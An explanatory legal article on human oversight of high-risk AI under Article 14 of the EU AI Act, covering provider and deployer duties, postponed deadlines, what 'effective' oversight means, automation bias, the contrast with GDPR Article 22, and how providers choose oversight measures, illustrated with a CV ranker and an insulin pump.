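# Human oversight of high-risk AI under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, and when human evaluation counts as oversight

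## What Article 14 requires, of whom and from when

Article 14 of the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (the AI Act) requires companies that build certain AI systems to design them so that people can effectively oversee them in use. For example, an employer receives 600 applications for a job, and software from an outside company reads the CVs, scores them and gives a recruiter a ranked list. The recruiter starts at the top and stops after about 30. If the software has learned from past hiring decisions to mark down gaps in employment, it will place people who took time off to raise children or recover from an illness far down the list. They lose their chance at the job unless the recruiter can see that something is wrong and has the power to act on it.

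The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a short list of practices and places its strictest requirements for permitted systems on those it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways a system can fall into this class. The first is to be a product covered by the EU product safety legislation listed in the Act's Annex I, or a safety component of one, where the product needs an outside body's assessment before sale. The second is to have a use on the list of sensitive uses in Annex III. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives exam scoring, credit scoring and CV-sorting software for recruitment as examples of high-risk uses.

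Annex III has an exemption for systems that do only minor or preparatory work, such as transcribing interviews. A CV ranker is unlikely to qualify. According to VinciWorks' *EU publishes landmark high-risk AI guidance*, a compliance trainer's summary of the Commission's draft guidance, the exemption will probably no longer apply once a system ranks candidates or shapes decisions.

The software company in this example is the *provider*, the organisation that builds a system, or commissions someone else to build it, and then markets it or starts using it under its own name. The employer is the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system under its authority. An employer that builds its own ranking tool and runs it under its own name is both. The recruiter is neither, but if the employer has assigned the recruiter to oversee the ranker, the recruiter is an *overseer*, shorthand for what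 the Act describes as a natural person to whom human oversight is assigned.

### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current wording, in five paragraphs. The main duty, in the first paragraph, is for providers to design and develop high-risk systems, including their human-machine interfaces, so that natural persons (human beings, as opposed to companies) can effectively oversee them "during the period in which they are in use". Because this duty concerns design, a provider does not meet it merely by telling customers to be careful. The Act does not define "effectively", and there is dispute over how much the word requires.

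Under paragraph 2, human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both when people use the system for its intended purpose and when they misuse it in ways the provider could reasonably foresee. If a provider markets its ranker as a way to decide which CVs to read first, but knows that busy recruiters will treat everything below the first page as rejected, oversight has to address that habit too. The paragraph places particular emphasis on risks that persist despite the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems, which include risk management, data quality, record-keeping, accuracy and cybersecurity. Oversight is therefore mainly a defence against the risks that remain after those requirements are met, and a provider that trained its ranker on poor data still has to fix the data, however attentive the recruiter may be.

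Under paragraph 3, how much oversight a system needs depends on its risks, its level of autonomy and the context of its use. Oversight measures are technical features or working procedures that let an overseer prevent or reduce a risk, and the paragraph allows two types. The provider can build measures into the system, where technically feasible, or identify measures suitable for the deployer to carry out. In the CV case, a screen showing why each applicant got their score would be a built-in measure, and a rule that no rejection goes out until a recruiter has read the application would be a measure for the employer. A provider may use either type or both, but it must identify the measures before the system reaches the market.

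Paragraph 4 is the most detailed. The provider must supply the system in such a way that overseers can do five things:

- **Understand and monitor the system (point a).** Overseers need a proper grasp of what it can and cannot do, and must be able to spot and deal with anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance. A recruiter might need to know that the ranker handles foreign qualifications badly.
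- **Remain aware of automation bias (point b).** This is the tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on what a system puts out. The Act singles out systems that supply information or recommendations for human decisions, and a ranked list of candidates is just that.
- **Interpret the output correctly (point c),** with the help of whatever interpretation tools exist. A score of 82 might measure how closely a CV matches the wording of the advertisement, which is a long way from a forecast of how well the applicant would do the job.
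- **Decide against the system (point d).** In any particular situation the overseer must be able to leave it unused, or to disregard, override or reverse its output.
- **Intervene or stop it (point e),** through a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings the system to a halt in a safe state, a condition in which it does no further harm. If the recruiter halts the ranker and 400 automatic rejections still leave the mail queue overnight, the state was not safe.

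All five points apply "as appropriate and proportionate", so a simple tool may need less elaborate arrangements than a complex one. The provider's duty is to *enable* the overseer, and a tired recruiter may still click through the list even if the system warns about automation bias and explains every score. Article 14 by itself does not make the provider answerable for every such lapse, although a design that predictably produces them is hard to reconcile with paragraph 1.

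Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. Two people must generally verify a match separately before the deployer acts on it.

### What falls to the provider and what to the deployer

However well a high-risk system is designed, Article 26(2) of the Act obliges its deployer to assign human oversight to natural persons who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The Act does not define these four terms. For the recruiter, they might mean enough experience to judge a CV without the score, some instruction in how this ranker works and where it fails, permission to move a candidate up the list without asking a manager, and enough time to read the applications.

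The instructions for use connect the provider's duties to the deployer's. Article 13 requires the provider to describe the oversight measures in them, and Article 26(1) requires the deployer to use the system in line with them. Article 26(3) leaves the deployer free to organise its own staff and resources when it puts the provider's measures into practice. Under Article 26(5), the deployer must monitor the system in operation. If it has reason to think that use according to the instructions may present a risk, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use.

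Recital 73 explains some of the reasoning behind Article 14. (Recitals are the numbered explanations at the front of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but they create no duties of their own.) The recital describes systems that respond to the human operator and have built-in operational constraints they cannot override. It also calls for mechanisms that help the overseer decide whether, when and how to intervene. This goes a little further than the five points in paragraph 4, because it implies that a system should actively help its overseer choose when to intervene.

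The recital lists overseers' competence, training and authority among the things that the provider's measures should guarantee "where appropriate", but Article 26(2) makes the deployer responsible for them. A software company can hardly train every customer's recruiters or set their powers, so the sensible reading is that the provider states what skills and powers the role requires, and the employer finds or trains someone who has them.

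This duty is separate from the Act's duty on AI literacy in Article 4, which covers staff who work with AI systems generally. EU legislators softened the literacy duty in 2026. The new text, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, requires measures to support literacy and adds that organisations need not guarantee any specific level in any individual. The amendment did not change Article 26(2). A general AI course for all of an employer's staff does not show that the recruiter in charge of the ranker is competent to oversee it.

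### In the loop, on the loop, and the two jobs of a human evaluator

People who work on oversight often use two phrases that do not occur in Article 14. With a *human in the loop*, no decision takes effect until a person has acted, so the recruiter must confirm each rejection the ranker proposes. With a *human on the loop*, the system runs by itself while a person watches and can step in. The ranker would send its own rejections, and the recruiter would follow them on a dashboard and could halt or correct them. Article 14 does not prescribe either arrangement. Under paragraph 3, the choice depends on the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Either label is weak evidence of good oversight, since a recruiter who confirms every proposal without reading it is still nominally in the loop.

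A *human evaluator* is anyone who judges an AI system or its outputs, whether to produce evidence about the system, to guard against its errors, or both. To produce evidence before launch, the software company might ask twenty experienced recruiters to rate a set of CVs without seeing the scores, and then compare their ratings with the ranking. This measures the ranker but does not affect any real applicant at the time. The employer's recruiter guards against errors by reading a low-ranked application and moving it up. If the employer logs each correction, the log also becomes evidence of how often the ranker goes wrong. Only some of this work counts as oversight in law, though compliance files tend to list all of it under "human oversight".

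### When the duties begin

Nobody is legally required to comply with Article 14 or Article 26 yet. Both were due to start applying to Annex III systems in August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. That regulation has been in force since 27 July 2026.

| High-risk systems | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as recruitment, education and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
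| Annex I products, such as medical devices and toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The delay was mainly due to a lack of technical standards. Once the Official Journal of the EU cites a harmonised European standard, those who follow it are presumed to meet the requirements it covers. This makes conformity assessment, the procedure by which a provider shows before marketing that its system meets the Act's requirements, much more predictable. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines of April and August 2025. One standard, on quality management for AI providers, came out in October 2026. The rest were still in development, so providers had no finished harmonised standard for human oversight.

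Under the amended Article 111(2), a high-risk system that is already on the market when the rules start to apply is subject to them only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The law firm Cooley reads this exemption as covering a whole type and model, so a provider that lawfully sold one unit before that date can keep selling others of the same design without complying with the rules. On that reading, Article 14 would not apply to a CV ranker that an employer buys in 2028 if the provider launched it in 2026 and has not significantly changed its design since. Frequently updated software may lose the exemption sooner, depending on which updates count as significant design changes.

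The relief is more limited for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Cooley presents 2030 as a general deadline for the public sector, but the deadline appears in a paragraph about systems already on the market. The safer reading is that a new system for a public employment office must comply from December 2027, like an equivalent private-sector system.

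The requirements are less settled for Annex I products. The amendment moved machinery into a part of the annex to which Article 14 does not directly apply. It also allows the Act's requirements, including those on oversight, to be limited where other product law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify those limits, so makers of medical devices, for example, do not yet know how much of Article 14 they will have to meet under the Act itself.

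### Where the Commission's guidelines stand

Article 96 of the Act requires the European Commission to write guidelines on applying the high-risk requirements, including Article 14. The 2026 amendment extended this task to the deployer's duties in Article 26, as the old and new wordings in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 96* show, but set no deadline for that part. The Commission had committed to developing guidance on the high-risk requirements during 2026.

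By early December 2026 there was no sign that the European Commission had published guidance on human oversight. In May it produced a draft on which systems are high-risk, and the consultation on that draft closed on 23 July, according to the law firm Arendt. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) expressly leave compliance with the requirements, and the obligations of providers and deployers, to later documents. Two other pieces of guidance have deadlines, but neither is specifically about oversight: one on how the Act fits together with product safety law is due by 1 August 2027, and one on plans for monitoring systems after sale is due by 2 September 2027.

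The oversight guidelines will not be binding when they are published, because only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. They will still matter a great deal to a provider that has to show its reasoning to an authority. A company that plans to launch a CV ranker in December 2027 has to settle much of the design well before then, and for now it must work from the wording of Article 14 and recital 73.

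## What makes oversight effective in law

Article 14 requires that people can "effectively" oversee a high-risk system, but the Act does not define the word. Suppose the recruiter with the CV ranker reads the top 30 applications, then clicks "confirm" on each of the 570 proposed rejections within an hour, spending a little over six seconds on each. Whether this is effective oversight depends on whether "effectively" means that a person takes part, that a person has the capacity to intervene, or that the risk to applicants actually falls.

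### Presence, capacity and result

The text of Article 14 gives very little support to the reading that human presence is enough. Under that reading, the employer has complied because a person confirmed every rejection. It is convenient for anyone assembling a compliance file, since a log of clicks is easy to produce. But it would make the word "effectively" in paragraph 1 redundant and most of paragraph 4 pointless, since a person can be present without understanding the system or being able to override it.

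The Commission's draft guidelines on classification also do not support the reading that a human's presence is enough for oversight. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary, human involvement does not take a system out of the high-risk class, and systems in that class need oversight to comply. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, which classifies the roles people play around AI systems, Baum and Laux (2026) argue on conceptual grounds that presence is not the same as oversight. In their view, someone who must click "approve" before anything happens, but does so without genuine judgement, is part of the process but does not oversee it.

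The Act also does not require a person to be involved in every decision. The Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI listed human validation of each output before it takes effect as one possible measure. Griesel and Matschak (2025) point out in *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal* that the legislative proposals did not require this.

The capacity reading fits the wording of Article 14 better, because paragraph 1 concerns what people *can* do and paragraph 4 concerns what the provider must enable them to do. A provider can build such capacities before sale, and an assessor can inspect them. But a capacity may exist and still be useless in practice. A recruiter may have a working "reverse" button next to each "confirm" button, but if the employer expects 570 files an hour, the recruiter has too little time for the button to help an applicant with a career break. So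 this reading needs some measure of how usable the capacity must be.

Article 14(2) says that human oversight "shall aim to prevent or minimise" risks, which offers a standard for judging whether oversight is effective. This purpose carries legal weight because the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) interprets EU law by its context and objectives as well as its wording, as it repeated in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023).

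A provider can comply with paragraph 2 even if the risk does not fall, although "effective" ordinarily implies a result, as when a doctor calls a treatment effective. The paragraph uses the words "aim to", which describe a purpose and do not promise an outcome. Paragraph 5, on remote biometric identification, requires measures that "ensure" that the deployer does not act on an unverified match, so the legislator could evidently have required a result in paragraph 2 but did not. A literal result test would also produce odd answers. A provider would be in breach if one unfair rejection slipped past a careful recruiter, or if its ranker had so few faults that the overseer had nothing to correct and so did not reduce any risk.

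Article 14 as a whole is therefore best read as requiring that overseers have a capacity, judged by results, that can realistically be expected to reduce the risks in working conditions the provider can foresee. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) comes close to this reading. It treats paragraph 1 as a minimum threshold, under which oversight measures must be capable of achieving their risk-reducing purpose. On this view, a single missed error proves little, but evidence that overseers hardly ever catch a type of error the provider knew about counts heavily against the design. The hour of six-second confirmations would fail the test, though whether the provider's screen or the employer's quota was to blame would still have to be settled.

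### How far the softer words reach

Three expressions in Article 14 weaken the duty, and providers will rely on all of them: "commensurate" in paragraph 3, and "enabled" and "as appropriate and proportionate" in paragraph 4.

The requirement that oversight be "commensurate" can raise the standard as well as lower it. A ranking system that sends rejections itself needs more oversight than one that only sorts a list. Griesel and Matschak add that every system within the scope of Article 14 is already high-risk, so the demands on oversight will generally be high. A provider can hardly claim that its system's risks are trivial, though it can argue for lighter measures than another high-risk system needs.

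The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" is more flexible. Sterz and colleagues conclude from it that not every system needs every item in paragraph 4 fully in place, and that only a case-by-case assessment can show which items apply. For example, a stop button adds little to a tool that runs for two seconds when a recruiter presses "rank". They acknowledge that, because of this flexibility, a provider cannot be sure in advance that a court will agree with its selection.

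"Enabled" is the word that keeps the provider from answering for every lapse by the employer's staff.

According to Griesel and Matschak (April 2024), the European Parliament wanted paragraph 1 of Article 14 to say that people would oversee systems effectively "as proportionate to the risks". The negotiators removed those words and put the idea into paragraphs 3 and 4. This suggests that proportionality governs which measures a provider chooses and how demanding they are, while the chosen measures must still be effective, though the negotiators may only have been tidying the text.

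The final text also softened one of the five points. The Commission's first draft required overseers to fully understand the system's capacities and limitations, which nobody can do with a complex model. Overseers must now "properly understand" the "relevant" ones.

### Four conditions for an effective overseer

Sterz and colleagues, a group of computer scientists, philosophers, psychologists and lawyers, start from the aim of reducing risk. They identify four conditions, all of which an overseer must meet to do this reliably.

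*Causal power* is the ability to change the system or its effects. Suppose the recruiter is alert, notices that the ranker is marking down career breaks, and wants to correct it. The recruiter moves twelve applicants up the list, but the software sends out rejections at midnight based on the original ranking. The recruiter meets every other condition for effective oversight but lacks causal power. Sterz and colleagues call such controls "pseudo-options", and their examples include a stop button that does not work.

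*Epistemic access* means knowing enough about the situation to deal with the risk, including what the risk is and which action would reduce it. The overseer does not need perfect knowledge. In this example, the recruiter is attentive and conscientious, and the recruiter's changes take effect, but the ranker cannot read a certain format of foreign diploma. It scores candidates who have one as having no degree, and the screen shows only the total score. The recruiter lacks epistemic access because they have no reason to suspect those scores.

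*Self-control* means that the overseer can decide on an action and follow it through. A supervisor of driverless vehicles lacks it if they see a warning, know that the remote brake will deal with it and intend to press it, but are so short of sleep that they nod off first. More often, self-control fails because the job is so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander. That case is less clear-cut, because an overseer who stops paying attention soon stops knowing what is going on, and so loses epistemic access too.

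An overseer with *fitting intentions* wants to do the job properly. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a racist who oversees a university admissions system and overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly. This overseer has the power, the knowledge and the self-control, and uses them to increase the risk. An overseer can also lack fitting intentions without malice. An HR manager told to invite only the strongest candidates may be reluctant to correct an unfair ranking if that means inviting people who look weaker on paper.

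Sterz and colleagues summarise effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions, because the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility on the account they adopt. They warn against treating this as a definition of legal responsibility, but it is still useful in practice. For example, if an employer names a recruiter as overseer but gives them no means of changing the outcome, the recruiter is not morally responsible for the unfair rejections that follow.

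Sterz and colleagues apply the conditions to Article 14 and to the deployer's duty in Article 26(2). They used the version of the proposal that Parliament approved and corrected in 2024, before the Council adopted the Act. In that version, Article 14(4) included the words "to the circumstances" after "appropriate and proportionate", but its five points were the same as they are now, so the comparison still holds.

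| Condition | Closest wording in the Act |
|---|---|
| Causal power | Article 14(4)(d) and (e), on overriding and stopping the system; Article 26(2) |
| Epistemic access | Article 14(4)(a) and (c), on understanding the system and its output; partly (b), on automation bias; Article 26(2) |
| Self-control | Article 14(4)(d) and (e); partly (b) |
| Fitting intentions | No direct equivalent; (b) touches on it |

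The gap in the last row is unsurprising, because product law regulates what companies do and barely addresses what individuals intend. Sterz and colleagues suggest that the Act's penalties give the parties some incentive to behave well, though those penalties fall mainly on organisations. An employer that wants overseers with fitting intentions has to rely on whom it appoints and how it defines the job.

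Paragraph 4 also falls short of the conditions because it mentions the system's output but not its input. If the software loses the second page of a CV during upload, the score may be a correct assessment of the first page. No explanation of the output will reveal the fault unless the recruiter can see what the system received.

Sterz and colleagues call paragraph 4 a loose collection of items with little structure, which includes both a very concrete stop button and a very vague duty about understanding. Their own four conditions are better organised. An assessor can use them to find what is missing, but not to decide whether oversight is sufficient, because Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and expressly leave open how much a given context needs. The courts will have to decide that, even for providers that follow a harmonised standard, because compliance with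 a standard creates only a presumption of conformity.

### Automation bias and the duty to enable awareness

Point (b) of paragraph 4 shows how hard it is to turn these conditions into law. The provider must enable overseers "to remain aware" of automation bias, which experiments have found in many fields. Laux and Ruschemeier (*Automation Bias in the AI Act*, 2025) know of no earlier provision of EU law that names a cognitive bias. Automation bias is also the only cognitive bias the Act names, although overseers are prone to others. For instance, some people trust an algorithm less than a human even after seeing that the algorithm is more accurate.

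The Act does not explain what a provider must do to enable awareness. The easiest response is a notice, such as a paragraph in the manual or a banner reminding the recruiter that scores may be wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will do nothing more. They argue that, because paragraph 1 requires effective oversight, point (b) requires measures that actually make over-reliance less likely. A provider can build such measures into the system's design, interface and instructions, which it controls. Efforts to reduce racial and gender bias in American courts suggest some options, such as on-screen prompts, slower decisions, simpler tasks, and records that show a pattern over time. For the CV ranker, the provider might remove the option to confirm rejections in bulk.

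A provider can also design a system to express too much doubt. If the ranker casts doubt on every score, recruiters may start overriding good rankings along with bad ones. Those errors harm both the employer and the applicants who lose out.

#### Who answers for a bias that persists

Point (b) places the duty on the provider, although automation bias arises at the deployer's premises. Tiredness, workload, training and accountability all influence it, and the provider directly controls none of them. Article 26(2) requires the deployer to supply competence, training and support, but does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think it plausible to read this duty together with Article 14, so that the deployer must address the causes it controls. On that reading, an employer is responsible for a quota that allows six seconds per file, and a provider for a screen that has "reject" selected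 in advance. Both will often contribute to the bias, and the Act has no rule for dividing responsibility between them.

Laux and Ruschemeier also reject the defence that a provider need only offer the means of awareness, whether or not any overseer becomes aware. They argue that the requirement of effectiveness loses its meaning if nobody checks whether the measures worked. The drafting history counts against this argument. Griesel and Matschak report that Parliament proposed that providers should *ensure* that overseers are specifically made aware of automation or confirmation bias. The negotiators replaced this with a more general duty about AI literacy. It is hard to read "enabled" as including a guarantee that the legislator considered and left out. A duty to test whether the measures usually work is easier to defend, because it follows from paragraph 1 and does not make the provider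 answerable for each overseer's state of mind.

#### Why awareness is hard to prove

A breach of point (b) can lead to a substantial fine, so someone may have to prove it. Courts routinely establish internal states such as criminal intent, but a single decision will rarely show automation bias. A recruiter who confirms a bad rejection may have considered the case and misjudged it. Psychologists establish the bias from many decisions, usually in experiments, and re-running a workplace as an experiment after a complaint would be slow and expensive. There is no standard test for automation bias, and the best-known test of unconscious social bias, the Implicit Association Test, is a discouraging precedent because researchers still dispute how well it predicts behaviour.

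There is also often no agreed right answer to compare the decision with. Laux and Ruschemeier take an example from other researchers in which a provider treats a selection as unfair if one group's success rate is below 80% of the best-performing group's. Ten women and ten men apply, and the system selects three women and four men for interview. The women's success rate of 30% is only 75% of the men's 40%, so the selection is unfair by the provider's measure. But selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal, and an overseer might reasonably conclude that nothing is wrong. EU discrimination law has relied more on context than on fixed ratios. So if the overseer lets the selection stand, it is unclear whether they relied too much on the system or exercised the judgement that Article 14 is meant to protect.

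For now, Laux and Ruschemeier expect such cases to depend on expert testimony about working conditions. A psychologist could examine what the overseers were told about the bias and whether the time stamps on their decisions suggest inattention. Such evidence would be damaging in the case of the 570 confirmations, but it is available only if the system kept the time stamps.

#### In defence of the wording

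The legislator had good reasons for not going further. Research on automation bias in the oversight of AI is still young, and the causes and remedies are uncertain. A duty to reduce the bias by a fixed amount would require knowledge that nobody has, and it would make software companies liable for things they don't control, such as how tired their customers' recruiters are. Stronger pressure against over-reliance could also lead people to rely on the system too little. Laux and Ruschemeier themselves offer a possible reason for singling out automation bias, which is that the legislator may have been more willing to accept human mistakes than mistakes that quietly hand the decision to a machine. Although the wording of point (b) is modest, paragraph 1 still requires that people can oversee the system "effectively".

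These are good reasons for not guaranteeing a result, but they do not justify treating a banner as sufficient or explain why the wording is limited to awareness. Some of the most promising measures, such as a lighter workload, may reduce the bias without making anyone more aware of it. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that harmonised standards refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, cover all relevant biases, and bind deployers as well as providers. This seems the more practical remedy while the standards are still being developed, because it requires no amendment and can change with the evidence.

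It would not help people affected by systems that fall outside Article 14. One ground for the Annex III exemption covers software that is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Automation bias can lead a reviewer to defer to such software whatever its provider intended. The provider decides for itself whether the exemption applies, and point (b) does not cover exempt systems.

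### Why Article 22 of the GDPR is a different test

Employers and banks already have to comply with another rule about human involvement, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The CJEU treats this right as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent.

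The leading case, *OQ v Land Hessen*, is usually known as SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her. It told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also pointed out that its clients made the lending decisions. A German court then asked the CJEU whether producing the score could itself be an automated decision.

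The CJEU held that a credit agency takes an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR when it produces a score that plays a "determining role" in whether a bank grants a loan, even though the bank acts on the score afterwards. "Decision" is broad enough to include a calculated score, the calculation was automated, and the German court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse the loan in almost all cases. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the CJEU reasoned, the agency could escape Article 22 by describing its work as preparation, and the bank could not explain a score whose workings it did not know.

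The EU's data protection authorities suggested in 2021 that qualified human oversight could ensure respect for Article 22 of the GDPR. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude from SCHUFA that such oversight may not be enough. In their reading, a decision can remain automated even when the responsible person has real power to depart from the score and knows about automation bias. This goes a little beyond the judgment, which depended on how strongly lenders relied on scores and did not examine the powers of individual bank staff. The CJEU also stressed that three parties were involved, so the same reasoning may not cover an employer that runs its own ranker.

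Even so, the two rules can produce opposite results for the same human step. Suppose a well-trained recruiter follows the ranker in the 98% of cases where it is right and catches its errors in the other 2%. This is excellent oversight under Article 14, but the 98% agreement is a problem under Article 22 because it suggests that the ranking plays a determining role. The difficulty is greater if the ranker sends its own rejections while the recruiter watches a dashboard. That may be enough for Article 14, but nobody has considered the applicants for whom the recruiter doesn't intervene, so the employer needs one of the exceptions in Article 22.

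A system can also fail Article 14 even when the decision is not solely automated. A recruiter may read every application and make each decision themselves, with the score as only one factor among several. But if the recruiter cannot know that the ranker misreads foreign diplomas, the error still influences the outcome, and the system fails points (a) and (c) of Article 14(4).

A lender that relies on the contract exception must offer human intervention to applicants who ask for it, and a competent complaints desk may satisfy that duty. Article 14 also covers applicants who never complain, so the lender needs someone who can monitor the system while it runs.

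Baum and Laux attribute the difference to the wording of the two provisions. Article 22 of the GDPR concerns whether a human took part in the decision, while Article 14 concerns whether a human oversaw the system effectively. Since SCHUFA, taking part has to mean more than following a score, but the contrast is still useful. The rules also bind different companies. The GDPR normally makes the employer or bank that uses the system responsible, whereas Article 14 places the design duty on the provider, which may never handle an applicant's data.

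Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending it in a separate bill, which the European Parliament tracks on its page *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. According to EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, the bill would have moved the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that by March 2026 a compromise text in the Council appeared to have dropped that change. An employer that uses a CV ranker today should check the current wording of Article 22, because the duty it imposes applies now, well before Article 14 does.

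## Choosing oversight measures for a system

The Act obliges the provider to identify suitable oversight measures before sale, but gives no method for finding them. A draft European standard, prEN 18229-3:2026, covers the method, and the order of its headings suggests five steps:

1. List the risk scenarios that remain after the other safeguards.
2. Estimate how fast each harm arrives, and whether an overseer can act sooner.
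3. Choose a type of measure for each scenario.
4. Decide whether the provider builds the measure in or the deployer carries it out.
5. Describe the measure in the instructions for use.

A provider may have to repeat these steps. If it finds at the second step that nobody can react in time, a better overseer will not help, and the provider has to change the design.

### The draft standard and its status

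CEN and CENELEC, two of the official European standards organisations, are developing the draft in a joint committee on AI. *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a project page of the German standards institute DIN, describes the draft as a document for all sectors, intended mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. The software company will therefore use it more than the employer that buys the CV ranker.

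Only the table of contents is free to read. DIN sells the full draft from 105.20 euros. The headings show which subjects the draft covers, but a provider needs the full text to follow it, since a heading such as "Limitations on residual risk" does not state the limits.

Human oversight had no draft standard of its own until 2026. In February it was still part of prEN 18229-1, together with logging and transparency, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), co-produced by the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC). In March, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), an entry in the register of the Serbian standards institute (ISS), listed a Part 3 on "Transparency and human oversight". By July, *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, listed three parts, with human oversight alone in the third. Some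 related documents therefore cite the wrong part. CEN and CENELEC's May draft on risk management, *AI Risk Management* (2026), still cites Part 1 for human oversight, although Part 1 now covers only logging.

In the summer of 2026 the national standards bodies put Part 3 out for comment, a stage called the public enquiry. BSI published the British edition of the draft, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), on 30 July. DIN published the German edition on 7 August and took comments until 7 October. By early December there was no public sign of a result, so prEN 18229-3 was still a draft and could change.

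If the national members approve the separate draft on oversight, it could become a standard quickly. To save time on the AI Act standards, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that they could skip the usual formal vote after a positive enquiry. They would then leave comments from the enquiry for the next version, so the first published text might keep faults that reviewers had already pointed out. The decision predates the oversight draft and does not name it, but it covers the standards the Commission requested for the Act.

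Rejection would delay the oversight standard, though perhaps not disastrously. ETUC reported that the draft on quality management failed its enquiry in January 2026 after drawing 1,288 comments. The committee revised it, and on 19 October the Commission announced that the Official Journal had cited the finished standard, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). If the oversight standard also took almost nine months from a failed enquiry to citation, it would be cited in the middle of 2027, a few months before the rules start to apply to Annex III systems. Until the Official Journal cites the standard, following the draft gives a provider no presumption of conformity.

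ISO/IEC 42105, an international document, gives guidance on some of the same topics. DIN's *Information technology* (2025) lists a November 2025 draft that was open for comment until 16 February 2026, and Portail Qualité still listed it as under development in July. It may help with design, but prEN 18229-3 has the annex mapping its contents to the AI Act.

### Listing the risks that remain

Oversight addresses the risks that remain, so the list of scenarios comes from the provider's risk management. Under Article 9(5) of the Act, the provider first removes or reduces risks through design as far as technically feasible, then controls those it cannot remove, and gives deployers information and, where appropriate, training. If a provider can train its CV ranker to process foreign diplomas correctly, it should do that before asking a recruiter to look out for errors.

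CEN and CENELEC treat risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm. Their risk management draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but lets them choose the levels. Two providers with similar products could therefore list different risks as needing oversight, and each would have to defend its own list.

A scenario has to be specific enough for somebody to act on. An example is "The ranker does not recognise a diploma, scores the applicant as having no degree, and the software sends a rejection at midnight." This identifies the fault, the person harmed and when the harm occurs, whereas a recruiter told only that "the ranker may be biased" would not know what to look for. The specific scenario also raises the questions of whether the recruiter can see the original diploma and whether anyone can withdraw the rejection the next morning.

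The Spanish AI supervision agency's guide to human oversight, AESIA (2025), came out of Spain's regulatory sandbox, a programme in which companies try out the Act's requirements with the authorities. The guide is not legally binding. It uses two invented cases. The first is a smart insulin pump for people with a chronic disease. A physical fault in the pump produces wrong blood readings, the system proposes an unsuitable dose, no doctor checks it, and the patient takes it. The second is a system that proposes how much public aid a family should receive. It might propose an amount that does not fit the family's income and needs, and an official might approve it.

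Both scenarios end with a person who fails to catch an error, but they leave very different amounts of time to catch it.

### Whether an overseer can act in time

Oversight can take place at several stages, including before a system goes into use. The EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), considers real-time oversight potentially the most consequential, because a person can still review the system's behaviour and step in. This is true only if the person has enough time to do so. The draft standard places its "Reaction timeframe" heading before the selection of measures.

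The comparison itself is simple. A person can prevent a harm only if

*time to detect the fault + time to notice the warning + time to understand it + time to act + time for the system to respond < time until the harm starts.*

Providers easily forget the first and last terms. A sensor may need several readings to recognise a fault, and a machine may take a while to stop after somebody presses the button. Providers also need to know how long the slower overseers take, at night and with other work to do, and not just the average. If overseers take 50 seconds on average and harm starts after 60, many will still be too late.

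#### The insulin pump

Suppose, for illustration, that the pump gives insulin automatically and a faulty reading makes it start an overdose. Harm starts after 60 seconds, when the patient has received a dangerous amount that nobody can remove. An alert goes to a nurse who oversees the pump remotely. The nurse needs 40 seconds to notice the alert, 70 to understand what is wrong and 30 to stop the pump, a total of 140 seconds.

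The nurse is 80 seconds too late. A louder alarm would not solve the problem, because a nurse who noticed it instantly would still need another 100 seconds. If a better screen also halved the time needed to understand the fault, the total would be 65 seconds, which is still too long. An alert therefore cannot be the safeguard against this overdose, however competent the nurse is, and a provider would be wrong to list it as one.

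The safeguard has to work without waiting for a person to act. The pump could refuse any dose above a ceiling set by the doctor, and fall back to a low, pre-approved rate when the blood readings are implausible. Switching the pump off might not be safe, since some patients cannot go without insulin for long. The ceiling is a built-in constraint of the kind recital 73 describes. It should be separate from the software that calculates the dose, because a fault in that software could otherwise disable the ceiling too.

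The alert can stay, but it is now used to notify the nurse that the pump has fallen back to the low rate and that somebody must decide what to do next. If the patient can safely stay at that rate for an hour, 140 seconds is plenty.

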